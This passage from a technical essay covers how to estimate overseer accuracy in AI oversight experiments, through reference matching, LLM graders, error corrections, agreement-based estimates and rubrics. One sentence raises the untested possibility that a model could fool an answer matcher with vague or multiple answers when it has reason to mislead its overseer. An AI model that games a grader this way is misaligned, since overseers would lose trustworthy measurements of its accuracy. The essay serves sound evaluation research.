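| DeepSeek v3 as a judge, no reference answer | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 1.7B as a matcher | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek v3 as a matcher | 0.98 |

When half the answers are correct, a π of 0.97 means agreement on 98.5% of answers, and a π of 0.72 means 86%. So a 1.7-billion-parameter model with a reference beat a 671-billion-parameter model without one. Judging an answer from scratch is nearly as hard as solving the problem, whereas a matcher may only need to convert units or recognise a paraphrase. Of the scoring errors in ordinary multiple choice, 85% were false positives, where the model picked the right option but couldn't produce the answer.

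The second row shows that two methods can give similar averages and still differ on individual problems. Judging each option separately put the model's accuracy at about 50%, close to the matcher's 52%, because errors in the two directions cancelled out, but the two methods often differed on which problems the model had solved.

MATH answers are mostly expressions that a program can compare, so the researchers also graded answers in ordinary language. Two of them independently marked four models' responses, 800 to MMLU-Pro questions and 792 to GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Recent models used as matchers agreed with a human about as well as the two humans agreed with each other. Strong models that judged without a reference did worse, and over 80% of their errors were accepting wrong answers. On GPQA-Diamond, models scored over 20% lower when they had to write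 the answer rather than choose it, and the best reached 60%.

The humans graded by comparing each response with the reference, because the questions were too specialised for them to grade any other way. Their labels are therefore gold labels for matching, and agreement with them doesn't show whether the references are right or complete. The annotation instructions in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025), for example, explicitly tell annotators to ignore what they know and judge only whether the proposed answer means the same as the reference.

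A matcher can also be stricter than people. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal questions, a language model matcher accepted 62.1% of GPT-4o's answers, while humans using the same official answers accepted 72.0%. The matcher's sensitivity was 0.85 and its false acceptance rate (1 − specificity) was 0.03. It typically erred by rejecting answers that were consistent with the official ones but less specific. Knight and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they replaced a weak grader with a stronger one under the same grading rules. Of the 94 definite grades that changed, 84 went from "incorrect" to "correct".

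### The questions that drop out

Matching was so accurate partly because Chandak and colleagues removed questions unsuited to it. Many multiple-choice questions make no sense without their options ("Which of the following is correct?"), and others have several distinct right answers. They first used a language model to cut MMLU-Pro from 12,000 questions to 5,500 that looked answerable without options. They then sampled 800 of those and kept the 493 that both annotators considered specific enough and uniquely answerable. On GPQA-Diamond they kept 126 of 198. Overall, they report losing more than half of the questions.

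The filter removed a large share of the law, psychology and history questions, and those that remained leaned towards science and engineering, where answers are often numbers. The high agreement figures apply to these remaining questions. The filter would probably have excluded an explanation of the bridge collapse, and the researchers say their results don't cover questions with several correct answers. They also didn't test whether a model could fool the matcher with a vague answer or several answers at once, which matters for oversight experiments in which a model has a reason to mislead the overseer.

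### Gaps in the references

Feng and colleagues measured the effect of basing labels on the facts instead of the reference. They used EVOUNA, a dataset of answers by five question-answering systems to trivia and search questions. People had labelled each answer by its agreement with a list of references. The researchers sampled 998 answers, about half of them labelled incorrect. For 400 of these, two annotators looked up the facts without seeing the references, and a third settled their disagreements.

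After weighting to represent the whole sample, about 30% of the answers labeled incorrect in EVOUNA were factually correct, while only about 4% of those labeled correct were factually wrong. Two of the rejected answers appear in the table of relations above. Columbus is the largest city in Ohio, and the reference answer, Cleveland, was out of date. The comic character Dame Edna Everage comes from Melbourne, and the reference answer, Moonee Ponds, is a suburb of Melbourne.

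The researchers then scored eight existing graders against the facts. A grader's strict error is how far its scores for correct answers fall below full marks on average, and its lenient error is the average score it gives to incorrect answers. For a grader that only accepts or rejects, these are 1 − sensitivity and 1 − specificity.

| Grader | Strict error | Lenient error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.821 | 0.010 |
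| Token F1 | 0.666 | 0.069 |
| Containment (the reference appears in the answer) | 0.284 | 0.058 |
| BEM, the equivalence classifier of Bulian and colleagues | 0.153 | 0.395 |
| PEDANTS, a classifier built on quiz rules | 0.164 | 0.318 |
| Language model, five-point scale | 0.161 | 0.071 |
| Language model, score from 0 to 1 | 0.169 | 0.062 |
| Language model, correct or incorrect | 0.198 | 0.027 |

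Each of these errors combines matching mistakes with gaps in the references, but EVOUNA's own labels give a rough idea of the proportions. Treated as a grader, those labels have a strict error of about 0.22 and a lenient error of about 0.06. If the labellers compared answers with references correctly, a perfect matcher would do no better. The last grader in the table has a strict error of 0.198, which is in that range, so nearly all of its rejections of correct answers could come from the references. Most of exact match's 0.821, however, comes from rejecting correct answers that are worded differently from the reference.

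The strict error of 0.22 also depends on how many of the sampled answers were marked correct. If 80% had been, instead of half, the same 30% and 4% would give a strict error of about 0.07. Exact match is also sensitive to answer style. It missed 82% of correct EVOUNA answers but 42% in an earlier pilot that asked models for concise answers, probably because many EVOUNA answers are full sentences.

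Medical laboratories have terms for this distinction. *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* recommends "positive and negative agreement" over "sensitivity and specificity" when a test's comparator is imperfect. Separate terms would help here too, because a matcher's "sensitivity" of 0.95 can mean that it accepts 95% of answers equivalent to the reference or 95% of correct answers, and the difference affects the correction.

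### Undoing the errors in two steps

If each question has one correct answer and wrong answers never match, the overseer with *a* = 0.70 and the expert with *e* = 0.90 give equivalent answers on 63% of the questions.

The matcher also makes mistakes. With a sensitivity to equivalence of 0.95 and a false acceptance rate of 0.03, it accepts

0.95 × 0.63 + 0.03 × 0.37 = 0.610

The raw score is thus nine points below the overseer's true accuracy. The first step removes the matcher's errors with Rogan and Gladen's formula, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies to language models that grade answers:

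(0.610 − 0.03) / (0.95 − 0.03) = 0.63

The second step removes the expert's errors. Because a match now requires both to be right, it is a simple division:

*a* = 0.63 / 0.90 = 0.70

Now suppose that some questions have several correct answers, and that when the overseer and expert are both right, their answers differ in substance 20% of the time. The two answers are then equivalent on 0.63 × 0.80 = 0.504 of the questions, and the matcher reports 0.494. The first step recovers 0.504 exactly. The second gives 0.504 / 0.90 = 0.56, so the corrected score is 14 points too low.

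Testing the matcher on a calibration set labelled for equivalence would not reveal this, because its sensitivity to equivalence is still 0.95 and its false acceptance rate is still 0.03. If *d* is the chance that two correct answers differ, the data determine only the product *a*(1 − *d*), where *a* is the overseer's accuracy. An overseer who is right 70% of the time with *d* = 0.20 gets the same score as one who is right 56% of the time with *d* = 0.

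A calibration set labelled for factual correctness gets around the problem. When this overseer is right, the answer is equivalent to the reference with probability 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72, so the matcher accepts it with probability 0.72 × 0.95 + 0.28 × 0.03 = 0.692. When the overseer is wrong, the matcher accepts 0.03. With those two rates, a single step gives

*a* = (0.494 − 0.03) / (0.692 − 0.03) = 0.70

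That one correction accounts for the matcher, the expert's mistakes and the differences between correct answers. Dividing by 0.90 afterwards would correct for the expert's mistakes twice and give 0.78, so experimenters need to know which kind of gold label was used to estimate their error rates. The 0.692 also applies to one overseer answering one set of questions. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that using the same calibration for several models needs justification. Using it for several protocols needs justification too.

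The two-step version also assumes that the matcher's error rates are the same whether or not the expert is right. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging Against the Reference* by replacing reference answers with wrong ones and asking language models to grade against the replacements. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy as a matcher fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Models often rejected answers that plainly matched the new reference, apparently because those answers contradicted what the models had learned in training. Larger models weren't reliably better than smaller ones in the same family.

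In an oversight experiment, such a matcher might accept an overseer's correct answer even though it contradicts a wrong reference. The individual grade would then be right, but the correction would give an inaccurate score. If the matcher accepted half of those answers in the first version of the example, the raw score would be 0.643 and the two steps would return 0.74 instead of 0.70.

### Filling the gaps

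One remedy is to collect several references per question. Suppose a question has three distinct correct answers, which experts and overseers give 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. When everyone is right, one reference covers the overseer's answer 46% of the time, two independent references 68%, and three 79%. Each extra expert costs as much as the last but adds less coverage, and Bulian and colleagues also expect diminishing returns from larger reference sets. A longer list is also more likely to include a wrong answer. Feng and colleagues audited the reference lists for 52 questions in their pilot and found that 11 were partly wrong. The grouping methods in the next section compare all the answers with one another instead of comparing each with the reference.

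Narrower questions instead reduce the number of correct answers. Question writers for some newer benchmarks are told to ask only for short, indisputable facts. The answer to "In which year did the bridge collapse?" is easy to match, but an experiment using only such questions can't show whether a protocol helps people judge explanations. Where the task can't be narrowed, a reference may make grading worse. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, found that references helped language models grade questions with a single answer. On news summaries, models given a correct reference summary without the original article did no better than models given only the summary under review. Adding the reference to the original article wiped out 82% of the gain in precision that the article had brought. An article can have many good summaries, so a difference from one of them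 isn't in itself an error.

A third option is to consult outside facts. Feng and colleagues built a grader, FactForm, that accepts an answer if it matches the reference and searches Wikipedia if it doesn't. A language model writes the searches from the question alone, so that the answer under review can't influence the evidence, and condenses the results into a short note. The model then fills in a form: whether the answer commits to one candidate, how it relates to the references, and whether the note supports or contradicts it. If the note doesn't address the answer and the answer differs from every reference, the model uses its own knowledge. A program turns the form into a score, with a penalty for false statements about the thing asked.

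FactForm's strict error was 0.082, less than half that of the grader in the table's last row. But its lenient error was higher, at 0.073 against 0.027, so it accepted more wrong answers. One of them put a gale at 9 on the Beaufort scale. The reference answer was 8, but a loosely worded note mentioned both numbers. On the answers that EVOUNA marks correct, plain matching was more accurate, which suggests that the extra facts help mainly when the references are poor. FactForm also cost about four times as much per answer. When a different language model filled in the form, FactForm's average error was no longer lower than that of plain matching. These results all come from short factual questions that Wikipedia covers, a task far from judging a model's explanation of something new.

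### Checking only the mismatches

FactForm rechecks only answers that fail to match. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) similarly counts an exact match on a search question as correct and has a language model review only the misses. Medical researchers call this method discrepant analysis. *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2016) explains that the method accepts a result as true when the new test and the imperfect reference agree, and uses a further test to settle disagreements. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, report that reviewers typically advise against it because its estimates are biased.

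The bias from reviewing only disagreements is smaller for open questions than for medical tests. On yes-or-no questions, the overseer and expert in the example agree 66% of the time, including 3% of all cases where both are wrong. A perfect arbiter who reviews only the disagreements adds the 7% where the overseer was right and the expert wrong, for a total of 73% instead of the correct 70%. On open questions where wrong answers never coincide, the total is 63% + 7% = 70%, which is correct. But reviewing only the disagreements can still only raise the score. An arbiter who is wrong one time in ten would correctly accept 6.3% of all answers and wrongly accept another 3%, for a total of 72.3%.

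A better design also sends a random sample of the matches to the arbiter. Feng and colleagues did something like this when they chose which answers to label. They took all 167 answers on which FactForm and the language-model matchers disagreed, plus a random 233 of the other 831, and weighted each answer to correct for its chance of selection.

Such a sample would have revealed the missing 14 points in the worked example. There, 19% of the non-equivalent answers are right when each question has a single correct answer, all of them because the expert was wrong, and 40% are right when questions have several correct answers. Checking 200 of those mismatches would estimate their contribution to the overseer's accuracy to within about 3.4 percentage points. This is a modest amount of work for trivia, where Feng and colleagues' two annotators reported 670 and 415 minutes for 400 answers. On GPQA-Diamond,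 Chandak and colleagues needed about five minutes per question just to compare answers with a reference, and an expert would need longer to find out whether an unmatched answer is right.

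## Estimating accuracy by grouping equivalent answers

When the experimenter has no trustworthy reference answer, they can collect answers to each question from several raters, such as the overseer and two experts, and have the matcher compare every pair. Equivalent answers form a group, and the groups take the place of categories. If the overseer and one expert say that flutter destroyed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge and the other expert blames the shallow deck, the question has one group of two answers and one group of one.

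Like multiple-choice letters, these groups have no meaning outside their own question, so a rater can't have a confusion matrix. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (Braylan, Marabella and colleagues, 2023) points to an older method, ZenCrowd, that gives each rater a single reliability instead. For open questions, this reliability is the rater's accuracy.

### Accuracy from agreement alone

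Assume for now that each question has one correct answer, that raters are right or wrong independently of each other, and that two wrong answers are never equivalent. Two raters then agree only when both are right. If *p*ⱼ is rater *j*'s accuracy and Aⱼₖ is the share of questions on which raters *j* and *k* agree,

Aⱼₖ = *p*ⱼ *p*ₖ

With three raters, the same cancellation as in the yes-or-no model gives

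*p*₁ = √(A₁₂ A₁₃ / A₂₃)

Three raters with accuracies of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 agree pairwise on 56%, 48% and 42% of questions. The formula gives √(0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42) = 0.8 for the first rater, and it also gives the exact accuracies of the other two. With 200 questions, the standard error of the first rater's estimate is about 3.5 percentage points, compared with 2.8 if the experimenter could check every answer.

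The method also allows a check of its assumptions, which the yes-or-no model with three raters does not. Three answers can be grouped in five ways: all together, two together and one apart (three ways), or all separate. The shares of questions in these five groupings sum to 1, so they give four free numbers for three unknowns. If the assumptions hold, all three raters should agree on a share *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ of the questions, which is 33.6% here.

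### What pushes the estimates up or down

The table shows what the formula returns for the same three raters when one assumption fails at a time.

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Any two raters who are both wrong coincide half the time | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Only raters 2 and 3 coincide in this way | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| The matcher accepts 3% of non-equivalent pairs | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
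| The matcher misses 15% of equivalent pairs | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Two correct answers differ in substance 20% of the time | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |

Merging errors, where the matcher accepts a pair that isn't equivalent, raise the estimated accuracy, as do wrong answers that happen to match. Splitting errors, where the matcher misses a true equivalence, lower it. Missing 15% of equivalences multiplies every agreement rate by 0.85 and every estimated accuracy by √0.85, or about 0.92.

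Coincident wrong answers raise the weaker raters' estimated accuracy most, so the estimated gap between the best and worst rater shrinks from 20 points to 15. They can also lower the estimate for a rater who never shares the mistakes. Suppose rater 1 is the overseer, and raters 2 and 3 are experts who learned from the same misleading textbook. The experts' shared mistakes raise A₂₃, which is in the denominator of the overseer's estimate, so that estimate falls from 0.80 to 0.75.

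The experimenter can correct for the matcher's errors by using a calibration set labelled for equivalence and applying Rogan and Gladen's formula to each of the three agreement rates before taking the square root. This can't correct for coincident wrong answers, because grouping two identical wrong answers is not a matching error.

The estimates are also too high when questions differ in difficulty. If three raters are each right 90% of the time on the easy half of the questions and 50% on the hard half, their accuracy is 70%. But any two agree 53% of the time, so the formula gives 73%.

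The check on three-way agreement detects some of these violations. If each question has one popular wrong answer and wrong raters give the same answer half the time, all three raters agree on 34% of questions, while the estimated accuracies imply 38%. Uneven difficulty has the opposite effect, with all three agreeing on 43% of questions when the estimated accuracies imply 39%. The two effects can cancel, so data that pass the check may still violate both assumptions.

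The coincidence rate also affects how much to trust a majority. Suppose raters 2 and 3 give one answer and rater 1, who is more accurate, gives another. On a yes-or-no question, the pair is right with probability 0.47. On an open question where two wrong raters give the same answer only one time in ten, the probability rises to about 0.88.

### How often wrong answers coincide

*Anchor and Check* (Chejarla, 2026) measured this for eight language models on six tasks with 1,000 questions each. Each model had a partner of similar size from a different developer. The table covers the four tasks with open answers: two sets of school mathematics problems (GSM8K and SVAMP) and two sets of factual questions. The last column applies the agreement formula to these averages. It assumes that all raters are equally accurate, so the estimate is the square root of the agreement rate.

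| Task | Accuracy | Partner agrees when the model is right | Partner repeats the model's wrong answer | Accuracy estimated from agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.32 | 0.97 |
| SVAMP | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.97 |
| TriviaQA | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.80 |
| NQ-Open | 0.26 | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.56 |

The formula estimates accuracy well on easy mathematics. On NQ-Open, its estimate is more than double the models' measured accuracy, partly because partners repeat each other's wrong answers and partly because models tend to succeed on the same questions. Some of those repeated answers may be correct but missing from the answer key, as Feng and colleagues found in a similar dataset, so the gap between estimated and true accuracy is probably smaller.

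Asking the same model again is a worse check than asking a different model. When a model's answer was wrong, a second sample from it repeated the wrong answer 41% to 77% of the time across the six tasks, so two samples from one model shouldn't count as two raters. Chejarla also compared three answers at a time: the model's own, its answer to a reworded prompt, and its partner's. When all three agreed, which happened on 70% of items, the answer was wrong 5.4% of the time. When only one of the other two agreed with the model's own answer, that answer was wrong 45% of the time.

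Two wrong answers are more likely to match when they are chosen from a list of options. Partners repeated a wrong choice 41% to 44% of the time on the two multiple-choice tasks. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), two models that were both wrong on a multiple-choice question picked the same option about 60% of the time, and the correlation was higher for more accurate models and for models from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), wrong models picked the same option 87% of the time, and a majority vote of 15 models scored 84%, compared with 91% for the best single model.

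These averages hide large differences between questions. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares how often each pair's wrong answers match with how often the other models' wrong answers to the same question match, because two models aren't necessarily alike if they make a mistake that every model makes.

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, separates difficulty from coincidence in a formula for the worst case, where every model on a panel gives the same wrong answer. The inputs are the models' average accuracy *a*, the correlation ρ between their errors, and the chance *s* that a wrong model gives the most popular wrong answer. For a panel of *M* models,

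share unanimous and wrong = *s*ᴹ × (chance that all *M* are wrong)

If a question's difficulty follows a beta distribution, the chance that all *M* models are wrong is the product of ((1 − *a*)*k* + *j*) / (*k* + *j*) for *j* from 0 to *M* − 1, where *k* = 1/ρ − 1. With three models, *a* = 0.7 and ρ = 0.5, that is 0.30 × 0.65 × 0.77 = 0.15. The first model is wrong 30% of the time, the second is wrong 65% of the time when the first is, and the third is wrong 77% of the time when both others are. If *s* is 0.5, the panel is unanimous and wrong on 1.9% of questions, compared with 0.3% if errors were independent.

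Liu measured this share for four models. It was 0.4% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and 4% on harder olympiad problems. On multiple-choice questions, it was 3% for graduate-level science (GPQA) and 14% for MMLU-Pro. A unanimous panel was right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500 but only 77% on GPQA. The panel was unanimous but marked wrong on six GPQA questions. Two of these were artefacts of answer matching, and others came from shared conventions, such as reporting a quantity in the default textbook unit.

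The formula predicted these shares to within about one percentage point on average, but *a*, ρ and *s* came from questions with known answers. An experimenter without a trusted reference would have to borrow them from elsewhere. Liu's results give some support for borrowing the pattern of wrong answers. When Liu predicted the panel's majority-vote accuracy on each benchmark using the pattern from the other six, the average error was 2.4 points.

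### When matches don't form groups

The square-root formula needs only a verdict on whether each pair of answers matches. Choosing a consensus answer requires sorting the answers into groups, which the verdicts may not allow. Equivalence should be transitive, so if A matches B and B matches C, A should match C. Real matching rules often break this requirement. For example, "The wind twisted the deck apart because it was too flexible" could match both "aeroelastic flutter" and "the deck was too flexible", though these two don't match each other.

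Numerical tolerance has this problem. If the matcher allows a difference of 1%, then 100 matches 100.9 and 100.9 matches 101.8, but 100 doesn't match 101.8. In Chejarla's example, a rule that ignores missing months and days matches "2000" with both 1 January and 2 February of that year, which don't match each other. Accepting extra detail can cause the same problem. *Addressing Uncertainty in LLMs to Enhance Reliability in Generative AI* (2024) groups two answers if either one implies the other. Under such a rule, "December 20, in Paris" would match both "December 20" and "Paris", which don't match each other.

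A linking rule turns inconsistent verdicts into groups. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) links answers that imply each other and puts everything connected by a chain of links into one group. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) also lets a statement join a group if it matches one member, then breaks up the larger groups with another algorithm. *Propaganda AI* (2025) compares each answer only with the first member of a group. This requires fewer comparisons, but the groups can then depend on the order of the answers, as Chejarla notes of a similar rule. The strictest rule requires every pair in a group to match.

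Suppose that a matcher accepts 95% of equivalent pairs and 3% of non-equivalent pairs, and that its mistakes are independent. Five equivalent answers make ten pairs, and the matcher accepts all ten only 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of the time. A rule that requires fewer matches keeps the five together more often, but it may also merge them with a non-equivalent group, since two groups of five have 25 pairs between them that the matcher could wrongly accept. The last column below assumes that all the answers in one group arrive before those in the other.

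| Linking rule | Five equivalent answers stay together | Two different groups of five stay apart |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair must match | 60% | Almost always |
| Each answer must match the group's first member | 81% | 86% |
| One match is enough | Almost always | 47% |

Strict rules split equivalent answers into separate groups, which makes raters look less accurate, while loose rules merge different answers, which makes them look more accurate. An experimenter can estimate accuracy under the strictest and loosest rules to see how much the choice matters.

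### LazySusan

Lin, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *Crowdsourcing Control*, designed their model to allow for workers giving the same wrong answer. Their system, LazySusan, collects answers to a question from online workers one at a time and decides after each whether to buy another or stop. Nobody has to list the possible answers in advance.

A worker is right with probability (1 − *d*)^γ, where *d* is the question's difficulty, from 0 to 1, and γ is the worker's tendency to make errors. On a question with *d* = 0.5, a worker with γ = 1 is right half the time and one with γ = 2 is right a quarter of the time. Workers are right or wrong independently once the difficulty is fixed, so the model lets some questions be harder for everyone.

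Wrong answers follow a Chinese restaurant process, named after an imaginary restaurant where newcomers prefer crowded tables. Each table is a wrong answer. If workers have given *N* wrong answers so far and *f* of them are the same, the next wrong answer repeats that one with probability

*f* / (*N* + θ)

and is new with probability θ / (*N* + θ). A low θ means that the question has a popular wrong answer. The second wrong answer repeats the first with probability 1 / (1 + θ). Lin and colleagues set θ to 1 throughout their main experiments, which makes that probability one half.

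LazySusan tracks the probability that each answer seen so far is correct and the probability that nobody has given the correct answer yet. It submits the most likely answer once the expected benefit of another response no longer justifies its cost. It then updates each worker's γ, penalizing wrong answers to hard questions less than wrong answers to easy ones.

Lin and colleagues tested LazySusan on 134 mathematics questions like those in the SAT, a US college admissions test. LazySusan got 99.25% right (one error), while a majority vote of up to seven workers got 95.52% right (six errors). LazySusan also used slightly fewer answers per question, 5.17 against 5.46. One question asked for the largest odd factor of 860. Four of the first seven workers said 43, which is the largest prime factor, and two gave the correct answer, 215, so the majority vote returned 43. LazySusan had estimated from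 earlier questions that the first three workers who said 43 were fairly inaccurate, so it kept requesting answers. After 14 answers, it chose 215 by six votes to five.

The method can fail on hard questions with a popular wrong answer, because it cannot distinguish a hard question on which everyone makes the same mistake from an easy one. Lin and colleagues prove that, for equally able workers, the first wrong answer to appear becomes likelier than the correct one when the workers' accuracy is below 1/(2 + θ), which is one third when θ is 1. In simulations of such questions, LazySusan's confidence in the wrong answer rose as more responses came in.

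LazySusan also avoids the matching problem. Its instructions told workers to enter 5, "not 5.0, and not 10/2", and each question had exactly one correct answer. Lin and colleagues left different forms of the same answer, and questions with several correct answers, to future work. Twelve years later, the survey *Quality Control in Open-Ended Crowdsourcing* (2024) still listed non-unique acceptable answers among the main challenges.

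An oversight experiment may benefit most from the version that estimates every worker's γ, every question's difficulty *d* and θ together, since γ and *d* determine accuracy. Lin and colleagues tried it on 200 questions about the area of a triangle drawn on a grid, with five answers each. It chose the right area 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.1% for majority vote. Many of the wrong answers were off by one, but the model treats 39 and 500 as equally wrong when the true area is 38.

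### Measuring distances instead of forming groups

Braylan and colleagues replace the matcher's yes-or-no judgment with a distance between answers. The experimenter supplies the distance function, often by subtracting an existing similarity score from 1, so a similarity of 0.8 becomes a distance of 0.2. The same methods then work for translations, rankings or boxes drawn on a photograph, without a linking rule.

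The simplest method picks the answer with the smallest average distance to the other answers to the same question. For three English translations of an Urdu sentence, the distances were 0.433 between the first and second, 0.859 between the first and third, and 0.876 between the second and third. The average distances are 0.646 for the first translation, 0.655 for the second and 0.867 for the third, so the method picks the first. Another method averages each rater's distances over all questions and always picks the answer from the rater with the lowest average.

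Their main model, multidimensional annotation scaling (MAS), combines both kinds of information. It gives every answer a position in a space of three dimensions, with the truth at the origin. The distance between two positions should be close to the measured distance between the answers:

measured distance ~ Normal(‖*x*ᵤ − *x*ᵥ‖, σ)

where *x*ᵤ is the position of rater *u*'s answer. Positions follow a normal distribution around the origin, with a spread that depends on the rater's error γᵤ multiplied by the question's difficulty δ. Answers that are close to many others end up near the origin, as do answers from raters who are usually close to others. An answer's estimated error is its distance from the origin.

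As with the square-root formula, this relies on raters' errors being independent. If the errors are unrelated and centred on the truth, the mean squared distance between two raters' answers, D², is the sum of their mean squared errors, and so

rater 1's mean squared error = (D₁₂² + D₁₃² − D₂₃²) / 2

Raters with squared errors of 1, 2 and 4 have squared distances of 3 (raters 1 and 2), 5 (raters 1 and 3) and 6 (raters 2 and 3), so the estimated squared error for rater 1 is (3 + 5 − 6)/2 = 1. If raters 2 and 3 share a bias that reduces the squared distance between them to 2, the estimate for rater 1 rises to 3. As in the example of the two experts with the same textbook, shared errors make the independent rater look less accurate.

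Braylan and colleagues tested the methods on tasks with reference answers, which they held back for scoring. The table shows the average similarity of the chosen answer to the reference, where 1 is a perfect match. The version with gold labels sets the raters' error levels from their performance on the 10% of items with known answers.

| Task | Random rater | Smallest average distance | MAS | MAS with gold labels | Best answer collected |
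|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese–English translation, set J1 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Translation, set T1 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Translation, set T2 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Marking patient descriptions in medical abstracts | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Marking names in news articles | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Drawing boxes around objects | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

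Every method of combining answers did better than picking one at random, but weighting raters by estimated skill added little further improvement. In simulations, weighting helped most with at least five raters of widely varying ability. With fewer than five, it sometimes did worse than treating all raters equally. In a simulated grammar task where most raters were poor, MAS gave the most weight to the worst raters, and it ranked raters correctly only when it had gold labels. An oversight experiment with one overseer and two experts has far fewer than five raters, so simple averages and a few gold labels are probably the better choice.

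The distance function matters too. On the T2 translations, a similar method that used a language model's representation of each sentence scored 0.28, higher than MAS scored even with gold labels. *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks* (Braylan, Alonso and Lease, 2022) suggests a way to choose a function without gold labels. Answers to the same question should be closer together than answers to different questions, so the better function is the one that separates these two sets of distances more clearly. Braylan et al. warn that this still measures agreement, and that annotators can agree because they share a bias.

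MAS also assumes that there is a single best answer. Suppose two raters say "flutter", two say "the deck was too shallow" and one says "the wind broke it". The last answer is vague and may be halfway between the other two. If those two are a distance of 1 apart, the vague answer's average distance from the other raters' answers is 0.5, compared with 0.625 for each specific answer, so the vague answer would be selected. Braylan and colleagues advise that a large range of equally valid answers can be a reason not to combine them. Their estimates are also distances from the truth, so an experimenter who wants the share of correct answers has to decide how close an answer must be to count as correct.

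### How well language models group answers

Most recent work on grouping answers is instead about detecting when a language model is unsure. Researchers sample several answers to one question, group them by meaning and calculate the semantic entropy, which is high when the answers are spread over many groups. They usually treat two answers as equivalent if a language model classifies each as implying the other.

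*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports a clustering accuracy of 94% in an audit of 100 factual questions with ten answers each. A language model did the first check, and people reviewed its judgements. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), several grouping methods agreed with human groupings on about 79% to 89% of pairs.

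A single accuracy figure for grouping isn't enough to correct an estimate, because splitting equivalent answers and merging different ones bias the estimate in opposite directions. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the two errors and cites an audit in which splitting was more common, mainly because of long-winded refusals to answer. Chejarla checked 200 pairs that a small model had grouped together and found that 8% were clearly wrong. This is the error rate among accepted pairs, and calculating the false acceptance rate would also require knowing how many non-equivalent pairs the model rejected. A calibration set for grouping should therefore include both accepted and rejected pairs.

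Even people may disagree on the right grouping. *Calibrated?* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) used a language model to group open-ended answers to medical questions, followed by a manual review of the groups. It notes that a set of answers can have several valid groupings, depending on the phrasing and the level of abstraction. "Flutter" and "the deck was too flexible" are different answers to an engineer, but both belong under "the wind and the design" for someone who only wants to rule out sabotage. The coarser grouping makes raters agree more often, which raises everyone's estimated accuracy. The experimenter should fix the level of detail before seeing the answers and use the same level for every oversight protocol.

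## Breaking an answer into yes-or-no criteria

Matching and grouping both compare whole answers, which gets harder as the answers get longer. An experimenter can instead list criteria for a correct answer and have a grader check them one at a time. A criterion is a statement that an answer either satisfies or does not. A rubric is the list of criteria together with a rule for combining the grader's verdicts. Zhou and colleagues used this approach, splitting each intended website into small requirements.

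A small rubric for explaining the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge might look like this:

| Claim in the answer | Points |
|---|---|
| The wind set the deck twisting | 8 |
| The twisting drew more energy from the wind | 6 |
| The deck was too shallow and flexible | 4 |
| The collapse happened in 1940 | 2 |
| The wind was of hurricane strength (false) | −5 |

Suppose an overseer writes that the wind twisted the deck apart in 1940 because the deck was too flexible. The answer includes three of the four true claims and leaves out the false one. Whether it counts as correct depends on how the experimenter combines the verdicts.

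If the rule requires every true claim, the answer fails because it leaves out where the energy came from. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes *PhysicianBench*, a set of 100 tasks with patient records, which applies this rule to 670 checkpoints. Programmers apply the same rule when they require code to pass every unit test.

If the pass mark is three out of four, the answer passes. This makes the criteria interchangeable, so an answer that omits the date and one that omits the twisting count as equally good.

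A weighted sum divides the points earned by the most that an answer could earn:

score = Σ *w*ᵢ*c*ᵢ / (sum of the positive weights)

where *w*ᵢ is the weight of criterion *i*, and *c*ᵢ is 1 if the answer satisfies it and 0 otherwise. The overseer scores 14/20 = 0.70, or 0.45 if the answer also mentions a hurricane. Correctness becomes a matter of degree, and strength on one criterion makes up for weakness on another. Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026), in *ExecRubrics*, point out that this treats each criterion's contribution as independent of the others. A plain sum can't express that one criterion matters only if another holds, or that one error cancels everything else. Their solution is to turn rubrics into short programs, which can, for example, apply special rules when a patient is allergic to penicillin. On health questions, though, the best of these programs preferred the better of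 two answers only 53% of the time.

An average weighted score also isn't an accuracy, because an average of 0.70 could come from an overseer who is completely right 70% of the time and scores zero on the rest, or from one who always leaves out the same 30% of each answer.

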